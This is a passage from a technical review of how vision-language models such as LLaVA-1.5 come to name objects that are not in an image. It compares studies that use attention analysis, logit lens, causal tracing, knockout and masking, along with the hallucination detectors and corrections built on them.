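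Other measurements suggest a less clear boundary. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) measured the share of an object's patches that decode to its name, using 170 COCO images with large objects. In LLaVA-1.5, the share averaged only 23.7% even in the best layer for each image, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33, counting the input to the first layer. In the newer Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5%, at layer 25.1 of 29. *MAP* (2025) reports that in LLaVA-1.5, confident traces of real objects are scattered over many layers and positions and tend to converge only beyond layer 24.

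Wang and colleagues divide the same model into four stages according to how object words distribute their attention. They number the layers from 1 to 32, so their layers 20–27 are the ones Jiang and colleagues call 19–26. The table numbers both papers' layers from 1.

| Layers | Two-stage map | Four-stage map |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | – | High attention to both image and text |
| 3–5 | – | Text dominates |
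| 6–19 | Visual information enrichment | Text dominates, image attention is low |
| 20–27 | Semantic refinement | Image dominates |
| 28–32 | – | Image attention falls, text attention rises |

Both maps show that layers 20–27 draw on the image and that the last five layers do so less. They differ on layers 6–19, where one shows high attention to the image and the other low. Some of this difference may come from how the two groups plot their data. Jiang and colleagues show every head separately, while Wang and colleagues plot one value per layer. If a quarter of the heads in a layer gave the image 60% of their attention and the rest gave it 5%, the first kind of plot would show several heads with high attention to the image, but the layer's average would be only about 19%.

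According to Wang and colleagues, the last five layers organize the output into a grammatical sentence. Attention weights alone can't establish this, but Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) offer some support in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They found that in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, the content of an answer emerged about halfway through the network, before its capitalization. They asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether a door was made of wood or metal, and applied the logit lens at the position of the answer. Around the middle of the network, the probability of the right word in lower case ("wood") jumped from near zero to between 20% and 70%. After layer 20 that probability declined, and the capitalized form ("Wood") became more likely.

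Layer numbers do not carry over from one model to another. Jiang and colleagues place the enrichment stage in layers 3–13 for Shikra and 3–14 for MiniGPT-4. They kept layers 5–18 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, although it has eight more layers than the 7B version.

### Where a wrong word takes shape

Jiang and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin in layers 5–18. Attention to the image was lower there for hallucinated words than for words naming real objects, and in the examples they show, different heads attended to different objects. They infer that the position of the next word receives a weak mixture of features from several objects, leading the model to name an object that is not there.

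They also trained a small classifier to tell real object words from hallucinated ones, using only the visual attention ratios of the heads in one span of layers. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random real word above a random hallucinated one, where 50% is guessing. It scored 90.2% with layers 5–18, 89.6% with layers 0–4, 87.3% with layers 19–26, and 84.3% with the last five layers, so the middle layers have only a small lead. The classifier may also be relying on how late a word comes in the caption, which is related to both hallucination and image attention.

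*When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) traces a hallucinated "yes" through the layers of a model. The score for "yes" overtook the score for "no" in the intermediate layers and was much higher well before the output, which fits the middle-layer view. But attention to the image was high in the shallow and intermediate layers while the error formed, and it peaked in the layer that produced the wrong token. The middle layers can therefore produce errors even when their attention to the image is high.

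### Restoring one activation at a time

Attention maps and the logit lens show what accompanies an answer. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, tested which parts of the model affect it. They took 500 COCO images and asked about objects that were present, in the form "Is there a dog in the image?". Each test compares three runs:

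1. In the clean run, the model sees the original picture, and the researchers record the probability of "yes".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the whole picture, which lowers this probability.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noisy picture but restore one activation, a vector computed inside the model, to its value from the clean run.

The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

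$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.30 and a restoration raises it to 0.60, the recovery rate is 0.5. Each time, Li and colleagues restored either the attention output, the feed-forward network's output or the token's complete vector, at one layer and for one of seven groups of tokens. The groups included the image tokens that cover the object, the object's name in the question, and the last token before the answer. For a model with 32 layers, this makes 672 different restorations.

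In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, the last token's attention output had a strong effect in the intermediate layers. Li and colleagues show the recovery rates as color maps, without exact values. On 3,000 questions, the last token's attention to the object's patches and to its name rose sharply around layer 15. When Li and colleagues restored complete vectors, the effect came from the image tokens in layers 0–10 and from the last token in layers 18–31.

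The late effect of the last token's complete vector is partly guaranteed by the model's design, because the model computes its answer from this vector alone after the final layer. The result for attention output is more informative because it isolates what a single layer adds. However, every question was about an object in the picture, so the experiment traces how LLaVA-1.5 recognizes objects that are present, such as a dog. The model might hallucinate an absent object, such as a microwave, through a different process.

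Li and colleagues used their finding to design a correction. They took the last token's attention and feed-forward outputs from the layers with the highest recovery rates and added them again in later layers. On POPE's adversarial split, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. Accuracy was 78.5% when they confined the method to the first ten layers and 80.4% when they confined it to the last ten. These results support the importance of the middle layers, but the gain is doubtful because the corrected model's F1 was 84.2, the same score that Liu, Li and colleagues had reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B without any correction.

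### Blocking the image layer by layer

Attention knockout removes information by setting the attention scores of chosen tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If blocking attention to the image from some layer onwards doesn't change the output, the model doesn't need direct access to the image in those layers.

Kaduri and colleagues did this with InternVL2-76B, whose language model has 80 layers, as it described 80 COCO images. They used GPT-4 to list the objects in the original description and in the one written under knockout, then computed an F1 score for the overlap. The highest scores were only about 0.8, mainly because it is often unclear what counts as the same object.

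Blocking the image from layer 40 onwards hardly changed the score, whether the block applied to the generated words, the instruction tokens or both. The score fell steeply when the block began between layers 20 and 40. With the image accessible only in layers 20–40, the score was between 0.75 and 0.81, so a quarter of the layers was enough for a nearly unchanged list of objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B used the image mainly in layers 4–20, about half of the network.

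This experiment is especially relevant to hallucination because it uses whole descriptions and compares them with the model's own earlier output. Hallucinated objects in the original description count towards the overlap like any others. If attention in the second half of the network determined which objects the model hallucinates, blocking it should have changed the list. The imprecise matching, which limits the score to 0.8 in any case, could hide a few such changes.

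The descriptions did depend on direct attention to the image in some layers. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention from the generated words to the image in all 80 layers, the score fell to 0.4. The model still mentioned a pigeon, because the instruction tokens had picked up the main content of the picture, but it left out the bagel under the pigeon and a plastic spoon nearby. In another picture, it described a man's white cap as black.

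Neo and colleagues studied a smaller task in LLaVA-1.5. They wrote 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", began the model's reply with "It is a", and blocked attention from the last token to parts of the image in spans of ten or eleven layers. The table shows how much of the original performance remained, where 1.00 means no loss.

| Layers blocked | Patches on and next to the object | All other patches |
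|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The object's own patches mattered most in layers 15–24. Blocking them in layers 21–31 still reduced performance by 11%, so late attention has some effect when the model names an object. But the two ranges share layers 21–24, and the table doesn't show whether the loss comes from those layers or from layers 25–31. With 100 questions, the difference between 0.82 and 0.89 is only about seven answers.

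For questions that require less direct naming, the information leaves the image tokens earlier. Zhang and colleagues used six types of question about photographs, all of which LLaVA-1.5-13B could nearly always answer. They blocked attention between groups of tokens in nine neighboring layers at a time and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered that probability by about 60% in layers 0–4 and, for four of the six types, by about 21% around layer 10. The early drop came mainly from blocking patches outside the objects in question, and the drop around layer 10 came mainly from blocking patches on them. Blocking attention from the last token to the image had almost no effect, but blocking its attention to the question tokens in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to 30%. The question tokens had therefore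 collected the visual information in the first part of the network and passed it on to the last token.

In newer models, the important layers can be later. Osaka and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, on counting objects in synthetic scenes. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking the answer's access to the image only from layer 40 onwards reduced accuracy about as much as blocking it in every layer, so the access that mattered was in the last 24 layers. Relative to depth, this is close to where Wang and colleagues find that image attention peaks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and well after layers 5–18. When the model answered without reasoning first, the question tokens needed access to the image up to about layer 44 for the synthetic scenes but only up to about layer 24 for photographs.

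### What weak late attention can and cannot explain

A model may work without a connection it normally uses. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, show this with pairs of pictures that call for different answers to the same question. While Qwen3-VL-4B processed one picture, they replaced the vectors of either the image tokens or the text tokens with those from the other picture. If the answer changed to fit the second picture, the model had been relying on the replaced vectors.

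When the model had to name an object, replacing the image vectors changed the answer even deep in the network, while replacing the text vectors in any single layer had no effect. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the text vectors in all layers at once, 96.7% of answers about 61 pairs of photographs still followed the image. The last token therefore normally gets an object's identity directly from the image tokens, in the later layers. Yet when they blocked this direct attention in every layer, accuracy on photographs rose by 1.4 points. The question tokens also held the information, and the model could use them instead.

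Corrupting the image in a test can activate the same fallback. When Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of pure noise and restored only the text vectors, it still named the object correctly in 81.9% of cases. They therefore advise caution with methods that corrupt the image, which would include Li and colleagues' causal tracing. Such methods can show that information is able to take a particular route, but not that it usually does.

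If weak attention to the image in late layers caused most hallucinations, removing the remaining attention should make descriptions clearly worse. In InternVL2-76B, removing all attention to the image from the second half of the network barely changed which objects the model mentioned. The later layers may not have needed the image, or they may have obtained the same information from the text. In either case, a shortage of attention in those layers can hardly explain most of the errors.

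The argument is weaker for other models and tasks. Neo and colleagues measured a real loss in layers 21–31, and Osaka and colleagues showed that the second half of a network is sometimes necessary. Zhang and colleagues also used almost only questions that the models answered correctly, so their experiments show where models get the evidence for right answers. Wrong answers on blurred or crowded pictures could depend more on the late layers.

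These experiments also don't show that extra attention to the image in the last layers would be useless. If a head gives the image 5% of its weight, a knockout removes that 5%, while raising it to 40% makes the image's contribution eight times as large. The head might then supply evidence that normally has no influence on the word. Jiang and colleagues increased attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that this sharply reduced hallucination when applied in layers 5–18 but not in layers 27–31, though this was one method with one setting.

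## The view that the model looks at the image but misreads it

A model can attend strongly to a picture and still name an object that is not in it. In an example from *VOPE* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates a bowl while attending heavily to a region that shows something else. According to a third view of object hallucination, such errors are typical, and what the attended patches contain matters more than how much attention they get.

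Wang and colleagues adopted this view after finding that real and hallucinated objects get similar attention in layers 20–27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports comparable or higher attention for hallucinated objects at the same position in a caption. Wang and colleagues decoded the patches that the model attended to most, then hid those patches to see whether the hallucination disappeared.

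### Decoding the most-attended patches

Wang and colleagues used CHAIR to sort the object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions into real and hallucinated ones. For each word, they applied the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention in layers 20–27. These tokens tended to decode to the object's name or a related word when the object was real, but not when it was hallucinated. In one caption, the model mentioned a cell phone while attending to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to "cell phone".

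They turned this difference into a detector, which works in three steps:

1. It picks out the object words, using a threshold of 15% for attention to the image in layers 20–27.
2. It finds the three image tokens that each object word attends to most, and uses the lens to get the top word for each.
3. It compares these words with the object word using WordNet, a database of word meanings, so that "vehicle" can match "car". If the match is too weak, it labels the object hallucinated.

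The detector's F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the detector of Jiang and colleagues, which uses summed attention to the image in layers 5–18. The size of this gap is uncertain, because *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.76 for the summed-attention detector on the same model, with different images and labels.

The most-attended patches seem to be unusually easy to decode. Neo and colleagues found that only 23.7% of a large object's patches decoded to its name. If the detector chose three of these patches at random, and each decoded independently of the others, all three would fail for 44% of real objects ($0.763^3$). The detector would wrongly flag those objects as hallucinated, and it could not reach its precision of 0.79 unless about two thirds of the tested objects were hallucinated. Accepting related words, as well as the object's name,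 also helps the detector.

### Hiding the most-attended patches

A mismatch between a patch and a word does not show that the patch led the model to write the word, so Wang and colleagues masked the most-attended patches and had the model describe the picture again. In about two thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared. They call these cases visual uncertainty because the masked regions were often blurry or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl.

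In the other third, the same word came back and the model's attention moved to other patches. The logit lens correctly decoded these patches as objects in the picture, but the model still wrote the hallucinated word. Wang and colleagues call these cases contextual prior and give the example of a microwave in a kitchen. They suggest that the model has learned to attend to some region before it names an object, and that in these cases the routine has little effect on which word it writes. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* describes a compatible pattern. In intermediate layers, the attention for real object words focuses on the object, while the attention for hallucinated object words mostly resembles the attention map of the user's instruction.

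A word that disappears after masking is harder to interpret than one that persists. The model writes a whole new description, so "bowl" may be missing only because the new text developed differently. It would help to compare the result with masking an equal area elsewhere in the picture and with masking the most-attended patches of real objects.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, made the first comparison in a related task, using pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each picture, they measured the margin, which is the score of the answer that fits the image minus the score of the expected answer. In ten of eleven open models, turning the contradicting object gray lowered the margin more than turning the rest of the picture gray. Graying an area of the same size elsewhere changed the margin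 by at most 0.13 logits. The effect of a small edit therefore depends on where it falls, which supports the masking experiment. However, these objects were really in the pictures, and the models gave short answers, which had less room to diverge than a caption would.

### A different remedy for each type

Wang and colleagues also built a correction on this experiment. When their detector flags an object, they mask its most-attended patches and regenerate the description. If the object disappears, they keep the new description. If it persists, they change the scores from which the model chooses its words:

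$$z = (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{vis}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{mask}}$$

Here $z_{\text{mask}}$ contains the model's scores for the masked picture, and $z_{\text{vis}}$ contains the logit lens scores for the most-attended image token. Suppose "microwave" scores 6 and "oven" scores 4 for the masked picture, while "microwave" scores 1 and "oven" scores 8 for the image token. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, "microwave" gets 4.5 and "oven" gets 5.2, so the model writes "oven".

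The table shows CHAIR_S, in percent, on 500 COCO images. PAI, the method by Liu, Zheng and Chen that raises attention to the image, also uses contrastive decoding against the model's scores without the image.

| Model | Greedy decoding | PAI | Detection and targeted remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| Shikra-7B | 58.4 | 37.9 | 31.4 |
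| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4 | 24.7 | 24.0 |

The targeted remedies also reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with any hallucination on AMBER, from 32.0% to 14.7%. The descriptions still mentioned about 51% of the annotated objects, so the reduction did not come from naming fewer real objects.

These results support the method more strongly than they support the view that the model misreads the image. PAI is based on the opposite view, that the model attends too little to the image, and it achieves most of the same reduction in hallucination. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the newest of the four models, the two methods differ by 0.7 points, or three or four captions out of 500.

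### Zeroing a few image tokens

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on the image tokens instead of the picture. In layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the attention of object words is most concentrated on the right object, they identified the five image tokens each hallucinated word attended to most. They replaced these tokens with vectors of zeros and had the model describe the picture again.

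In their first example, the model described a fruit stand and mentioned apples and oranges that were not there. Zeroing 14 tokens removed both from the description and added the kiwis that the model had missed. Zeroing just three of those tokens, all from a region showing papaya, had the same effect.

The logit lens decoded these three tokens as "apple" and "orange". Wang and colleagues report a different pattern, in which the patches behind a hallucinated object don't decode to its name. If an image token does decode to the name of a hallucinated object, their detector will classify the object as real. Such cases may account for some of the roughly 20% of hallucinated objects that the detector misses. Che and colleagues also note that the lens fails to identify some of the tokens that produce hallucinations.

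For a larger test, Che and colleagues collected 200 COCO images on which LLaVA-1.5 reliably hallucinates, with 284 hallucinated objects and 333 real ones. Zeroing the five most-attended tokens for each hallucinated object removed 74% of these objects. Zeroing the top eight removed about 80% of hallucinated objects but only about 10% of real ones.

Object size may explain some of this difference. A real couch can cover a hundred patches, so most of the evidence for it remains after eight tokens are removed, while a bread bin that the model mistakes for a microwave may cover only ten. The few real objects that disappeared tended to be small or at the edge of the picture, so a fairer test would match real and hallucinated objects by the area the model relies on.

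Che and colleagues also replaced the same tokens with alternatives to zeros. Replacing them with the average image token removed 67% of the hallucinated objects, compared with 63% for a random image token and 61% for a neighboring token. The effect therefore does not depend on the unusual zero vectors. But all of these tests change the most-attended tokens, so they do not show how many hallucinations would disappear after an equally small change to other tokens.

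EAZY corrects hallucinations without knowing in advance which objects are hallucinated. It first zeroes the top image tokens of every object in the description and treats the objects that disappear as hallucinated. It then restores the original image tokens and zeroes only those behind the suspected hallucinations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this affects an average of 9 of the 576 tokens, or 1.6%. CHAIR_S fell from 49.6% to 38.8% for this model, from 55.8% to 26.6% for Shikra, and from 32.8% to 26.8% for LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA model.

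### Where the 80% figure comes from

Che and colleagues attribute 80% of hallucinated objects to visual bias, 8.6% to the language prior and 11.4% to other causes. To get these figures, they added 300 steps of random noise to their 200 images, which hid most of the visual content, and had LLaVA-1.5 describe them again. Only 20% of the original hallucinated objects reappeared, so they assigned the other 80% to visual bias. Of those that reappeared, 43% had also survived EAZY on the clear pictures, and they assigned these to the language prior:

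$$0.20 \times 0.43 = 0.086, \qquad 0.20 \times 0.57 = 0.114$$

This calculation assumes that any object that disappears under noise had a visual cause. But noise also changes the text the model writes, which the language prior depends on. If noise hides the kitchen, the model no longer writes "a kitchen with an oven", so nothing in the caption makes "microwave" likely. The microwave then disappears and is counted as visual bias, even if the earlier text alone had produced it. Che and colleagues also observed that descriptions became shorter as the noise increased, which removes objects for another reason.

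Liu, Zheng and Chen's text inertia test keeps the preceding text instead. A hallucinated microwave could reappear in that test and disappear under noise, so it would count as text inertia in one study and as visual bias in the other.

Most of the objects hallucinated under noise were new, which Che and colleagues take as further evidence of visual bias. But a model that names objects in a picture with almost no visible content could equally be relying on its language prior.

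The 11.4% of objects assigned to other causes are a problem for zeroing experiments. These objects reappeared when noise hid most of the picture, so the model hardly needed visual evidence to name them. Yet they disappeared when EAZY zeroed a few tokens in the clear picture, probably because zeroing changed the course of the description. If so, some of the disappearances in the larger test, and in the masking experiment of Wang and colleagues, may also have had little to do with misread patches.

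The share of hallucinations that persist, and might therefore be due to the language prior, varies widely with the test, even within LLaVA-1.5:

| Test | Hallucinated objects that persist |
|---|---|
| Masking the most-attended patches (Wang and colleagues) | about 33% |
| Zeroing the five most-attended tokens (Che and colleagues) | 26% |
| Adding noise to the whole picture (Che and colleagues) | 20% |
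| Both the noise test and EAZY (Che and colleagues) | 8.6% |

### Removing the least-attended tokens

If a model misreads image patches that it doesn't need, it might hallucinate less with fewer of them. Wang, Yang and Zhou (2025) pursue this idea in *MINT*. They found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, most attention goes to the image in the first layer, to the question in the second, and to the system prompt from the third onwards. They conclude that the model has largely understood the image after two layers, and that the deep layers process it more than necessary. However, knockout experiments by Kaduri and colleagues show that descriptions depend on the image well beyond the second layer.

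The method ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive in layer 2, masks the lowest quarter in the later layers, and then applies contrastive decoding against the model's scores without the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on POPE was 82.1% originally, 82.4% with masking alone and 85.7% with both steps, so nearly all of the gain came from contrastive decoding. Masking half of the tokens without contrastive decoding lowered accuracy to 80.0%.

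The captioning results are also mixed. On 100 images with up to 64 new tokens, CHAIR_S fell from 25% to 18% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but rose from 22% to 23% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. MINT therefore provides little evidence that surplus image tokens cause hallucinations. It also removes the tokens that receive the least attention, whereas EAZY gets its effect by removing those that receive the most.

### Scattered attention and disagreement between heads

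Several studies from 2026 examine how a word's attention is spread over the image. Nguyen and colleagues found that the attention was compact for real objects and scattered for hallucinated ones. The total attention to the image doesn't capture this difference, since 300 patches that each receive 0.1% of a word's attention and 10 patches that each receive 3% both add up to 30%.

Nguyen and colleagues define a layer's dispersion score as $(1-m)\,H$, where $m$ is the attention that falls on compact groups of strongly attended patches, and $H$ measures how evenly the remaining image attention is spread, from 0 for a single patch to 1 for an even spread. This score alone identified hallucinated objects with an F1 of 0.77 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.73 in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B. They then added a second measure, the similarity between the word's vector and its best-matching patches.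 The full detector reached 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90 for the same models, respectively.

A wide spread does not always mean uncertainty, because a flock of sheep also covers many patches. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, therefore used a separate vision model to divide the picture into classes of content, such as "sheep" and "grass", and added up the attention that each class received. If $p(c)$ is the share of the image attention on class $c$, and there are $|C|$ classes, the entropy is

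$$-\frac{1}{\log |C|} \sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c).$$

With four classes, an even split gives an entropy of 1, while shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 0.42. Song and colleagues detected hallucinated objects by multiplying the total attention to the image by one minus this entropy. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this score ranked a real object above a hallucinated one 76.6% of the time, slightly more than the 74.9% for summed attention alone.

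Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, also found more scattered attention for hallucinated words. They measured how far each head's attention map differed from the average over heads. When the maps differed more, hallucinations were more common and the model's word predictions were more uncertain. The link with uncertainty also held for words that were not hallucinated, so differences between heads may be a general sign that the next word is hard to predict.

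None of this shows that scattered attention causes hallucinations. A hallucinated object has no region in the image, so all three views would predict scattered attention. Even if the language prior has already determined the word "microwave", heads that respond to microwaves have no matching patch to focus on. Che and colleagues found that attention was scattered for only some hallucinated words. For others, it focused on a look-alike, such as a real microwave that the model called a television.

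Song and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination by making attention more focused. This lowered CHAIR_S from 47.9% to 24.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.6% to 21.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B. However, their adjustment never lowers an image token's attention score and usually raises it, so it increases total attention to the image as well as changing its focus. It also made LLaVA-1.5-7B mention fewer real objects, with recall falling from 78.1% to 68.2%. A slightly stronger setting lowered CHAIR_S to 2.6% but reduced recall to 37.8%.

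### How the neglect view can reply

A third of hallucinations persist in the masking experiment, and defenders of the neglect view can cite these as support. The model produces the same word even though it now attends to different patches, which decode to other objects. One would expect this if the language prior determined the word. But these cases support only part of the neglect view, because although the image had little influence on the word, the model's attention to it was not weak.

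They can also object that masking changes the input as well as the attention. When Wang and colleagues hide a blurry patch, every layer receives a different image, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if the model had attended differently to the original. With more attention to the surroundings, the model might have recognized the patch as ground instead of mistaking it for a cell phone.

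Some of the evidence for misreading can also be interpreted the opposite way. Nguyen and colleagues observe scattered attention and poorly matching patches, and conclude from them that hallucinations arise mainly from language priors rather than the vision encoder. Li, Liu and colleagues also find scattered attention, but they report that attention to the image fades over long answers and that hallucinated words cluster where it is low.

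A model can also attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had marked the region of the image containing the answer. In models from several families, including LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma, the deeper layers attended more to this region than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, a model wrongly linked the brand name "Logitech" to a "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in training text. Attention to the right region doesn't prove that the model read it correctly, but it makes such errors hard to explain as the result of attending to a misleading patch.

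Visual uncertainty and the language prior may also act together, in which case sorting each hallucination into one of two types is too simple. Vankadaru and DuTell modeled the probability that the image determines the answer when it contradicts the model's expectation:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the picture, which falls with added blur or noise, and $\pi$ is the strength of the model's prior for the expected answer, measured without an image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $a$ is 0.31 and $b$ is 0.22, so halving the clarity lowers the odds in favor of the image by roughly 20%, about as much as strengthening the prior by one logit. Both effects were evident in ten of the eleven open models, and clarity also mattered in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In the open models, the two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation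 in outcomes.

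## Do hallucinated objects receive less attention than real ones?

If weak attention to the image causes object hallucination, a model should attend to the image less when it names an absent object than when it names a real one. Two studies tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of COCO images. Jiang and colleagues found clearly less attention for hallucinated objects in layers 5–18, while Wang and colleagues found no systematic difference in layers 20–27.

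Much of the conflict probably comes from where the object words appear in the caption. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late, when attention to the image has dropped for all words. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated and real objects at the same position get about the same attention.

### The gap in layers 5–18

Jiang and colleagues measure attention with the summed visual attention ratio, or SVAR. They take the visual attention ratio (VAR) of every head $h$, average it over the $H$ heads in a layer, and add up the averages for layers 5 to 18:

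$$\text{SVAR}_{5-18} = \sum_{l=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{VAR}^{(l,h)}$$

The sum covers 14 layers, so the score can range from 0 to 14. It averaged 1.70 for the 4,397 real object words and 1.25 for the 1,842 hallucinated ones. On average, therefore, about 12% of a head's attention went to the image for a real object and 9% for a hallucinated one.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the measurement on three other models, using a different range of layers for two of them. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random real object scores higher than a random hallucinated one.

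| Model | Layers | Mean, real | Mean, hallucinated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 75% |
| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 5.86 | 5.43 | 68% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 74% |

The difference in means is far too large to be due to chance. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the t-statistic is 32, and about 2 is usually enough for significance. But a t-statistic grows with the number of words, so it doesn't measure how well the score separates individual words.

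If attention to real and hallucinated objects follows bell curves with the same spread, the published t-statistic of 32 implies a standard deviation of about 0.50. The two means are then 0.9 standard deviations apart, and the curves overlap over about 65% of their area. Such curves would give an AUROC of 74%, which matches the reported value.

A detector that flags every object word with a score below 1.475, halfway between the means, would flag about 67% of the hallucinated objects and 33% of the real ones. In this sample, that is roughly 1,240 hallucinated and 1,440 real objects, so more than half of the flags would be false. About 18% of hallucinated objects would score higher than the average real one.

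Jiang and colleagues' classifier, trained on the individual ratios of all heads, did much better. Its AUROC was 90.2% with layers 5–18, the best of the four ranges, and only 90.3% with all 32 layers. Even with layers 19–26, where Wang and colleagues found equal attention, it reached 87.3%.

This is possible because each head's attention can differ between real and hallucinated objects while the average across heads stays the same. If one head gives the image 30% of its attention for real objects and 10% for hallucinated ones, and another head does the reverse, the average is 20% for both. A classifier given each head's attention separately could still tell real objects from hallucinated ones.

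### Equal attention in layers 20–27

Wang and colleagues averaged attention over layers 20–27 (19–26 in Jiang and colleagues' numbering) for the same model's captions of 500 COCO images, and found that it was similar for real and hallucinated objects.

In their supplement, Wang and colleagues report the same result for three more models, each in the layers where its attention to the image peaks: layers 22–29 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 19–29 for Shikra-7B and 15–28 for Qwen2-VL-7B. They say the difference is not statistically significant in any of the four models, but they name no test and give no figures beyond a chart of means and standard deviations.

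A difference like the one in layers 5–18 could go unnoticed in such a chart. Two means that are 0.9 standard deviations apart have widely overlapping ranges, even when data from thousands of words leave no doubt that the means differ. The supplement also plots attention layer by layer, and the curves for real and hallucinated objects look much alike throughout the network. But the scale runs from 0 to 1, so a gap of three percentage points would be hard to see.

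Wang and colleagues' detection results suggest a gap in attention between real and hallucinated objects in the earlier layers. When they used SVAR from layers 5–18 to detect hallucinated objects, its precision was 65%. A score unrelated to hallucination would have a precision equal to the share of tested objects that were hallucinated. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, that share was about 30%. Unless nearly two thirds of the objects in Wang and colleagues' test were hallucinated, SVAR must have carried some information about hallucination.

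### Explanations that fail

The choice between summing and averaging can't explain the conflict. An average over 14 layers is the sum divided by 14, so both give the same ranking of the words, the same overlap and the same AUROC.

A difference between models can't explain it either, because both groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang and colleagues' smaller sample doesn't explain it, because a gap like the one in layers 5–18 would still give a t-statistic of about 16 with a quarter as many images.

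The difference in layers could still explain why the results differ, since neither group reports exact average attention figures for the other's range of layers. But if hallucinated objects really got too little visual information, it would be odd for the attention gap between them and real objects to close in the layers where object words attend to the image most.

### Words at the same position

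*HaloProbe* offers an explanation based on where words appear in the caption. The study used LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images and measured attention in layers 5–18, where Jiang and colleagues had found the gap. Its measure differed slightly from SVAR because it averaged attention over the 20 most-attended patches instead of summing it over all 576.

Across all words, real objects received more attention than hallucinated ones, as Jiang and colleagues had found. But attention to both kinds of object fell through the caption, and hallucinated objects came later on average. In most individual positions, hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as real ones.

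This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The invented figures below show how it can happen with 100 real and 100 hallucinated objects.

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 20% attention (80 words) | 10% attention (20 words) | 18.0% |
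| Hallucinated objects | 22% attention (20 words) | 11% attention (80 words) | 13.2% |

Hallucinated objects get more attention both early and late, yet their overall average is lower because most of them come late.

Repeated mentions also affect the comparison. LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the image more when it first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again, and it repeats real objects more often than hallucinated ones. At a given position, a larger share of real-object mentions are therefore repeats, which lowers their average attention. When *HaloProbe* compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

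The study also examined first mentions in the first ten and last ten of the 32 layers. In the first ten, attention to the image fell quickly as the caption grew and was similar for real and hallucinated objects. In the last ten, it stayed fairly stable, and hallucinated objects sometimes received more attention than real ones. These results suggest that too little attention to the image does not alone explain hallucination.

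The stable attention in the last layers may also explain why Wang and colleagues found no gap. A late position lowers a word's attention score only in layers where attention declines over the caption. It would therefore create a gap in layers 5–18 but little or none in layers 20–27, most of which are among the last ten. Jiang and colleagues chart where real and hallucinated objects occur in the captions in their supplement, but they do not adjust for position when they compare scores.

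### A detector that uses only position

If a word's position in the caption causes most of the attention gap, position alone should detect hallucinations about as well as attention does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,000 COCO images in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. Their simplest detector counts how many tokens into the caption an object first appears, and treats later objects as more likely to be hallucinated. It doesn't use the image or any of the model's internal signals.

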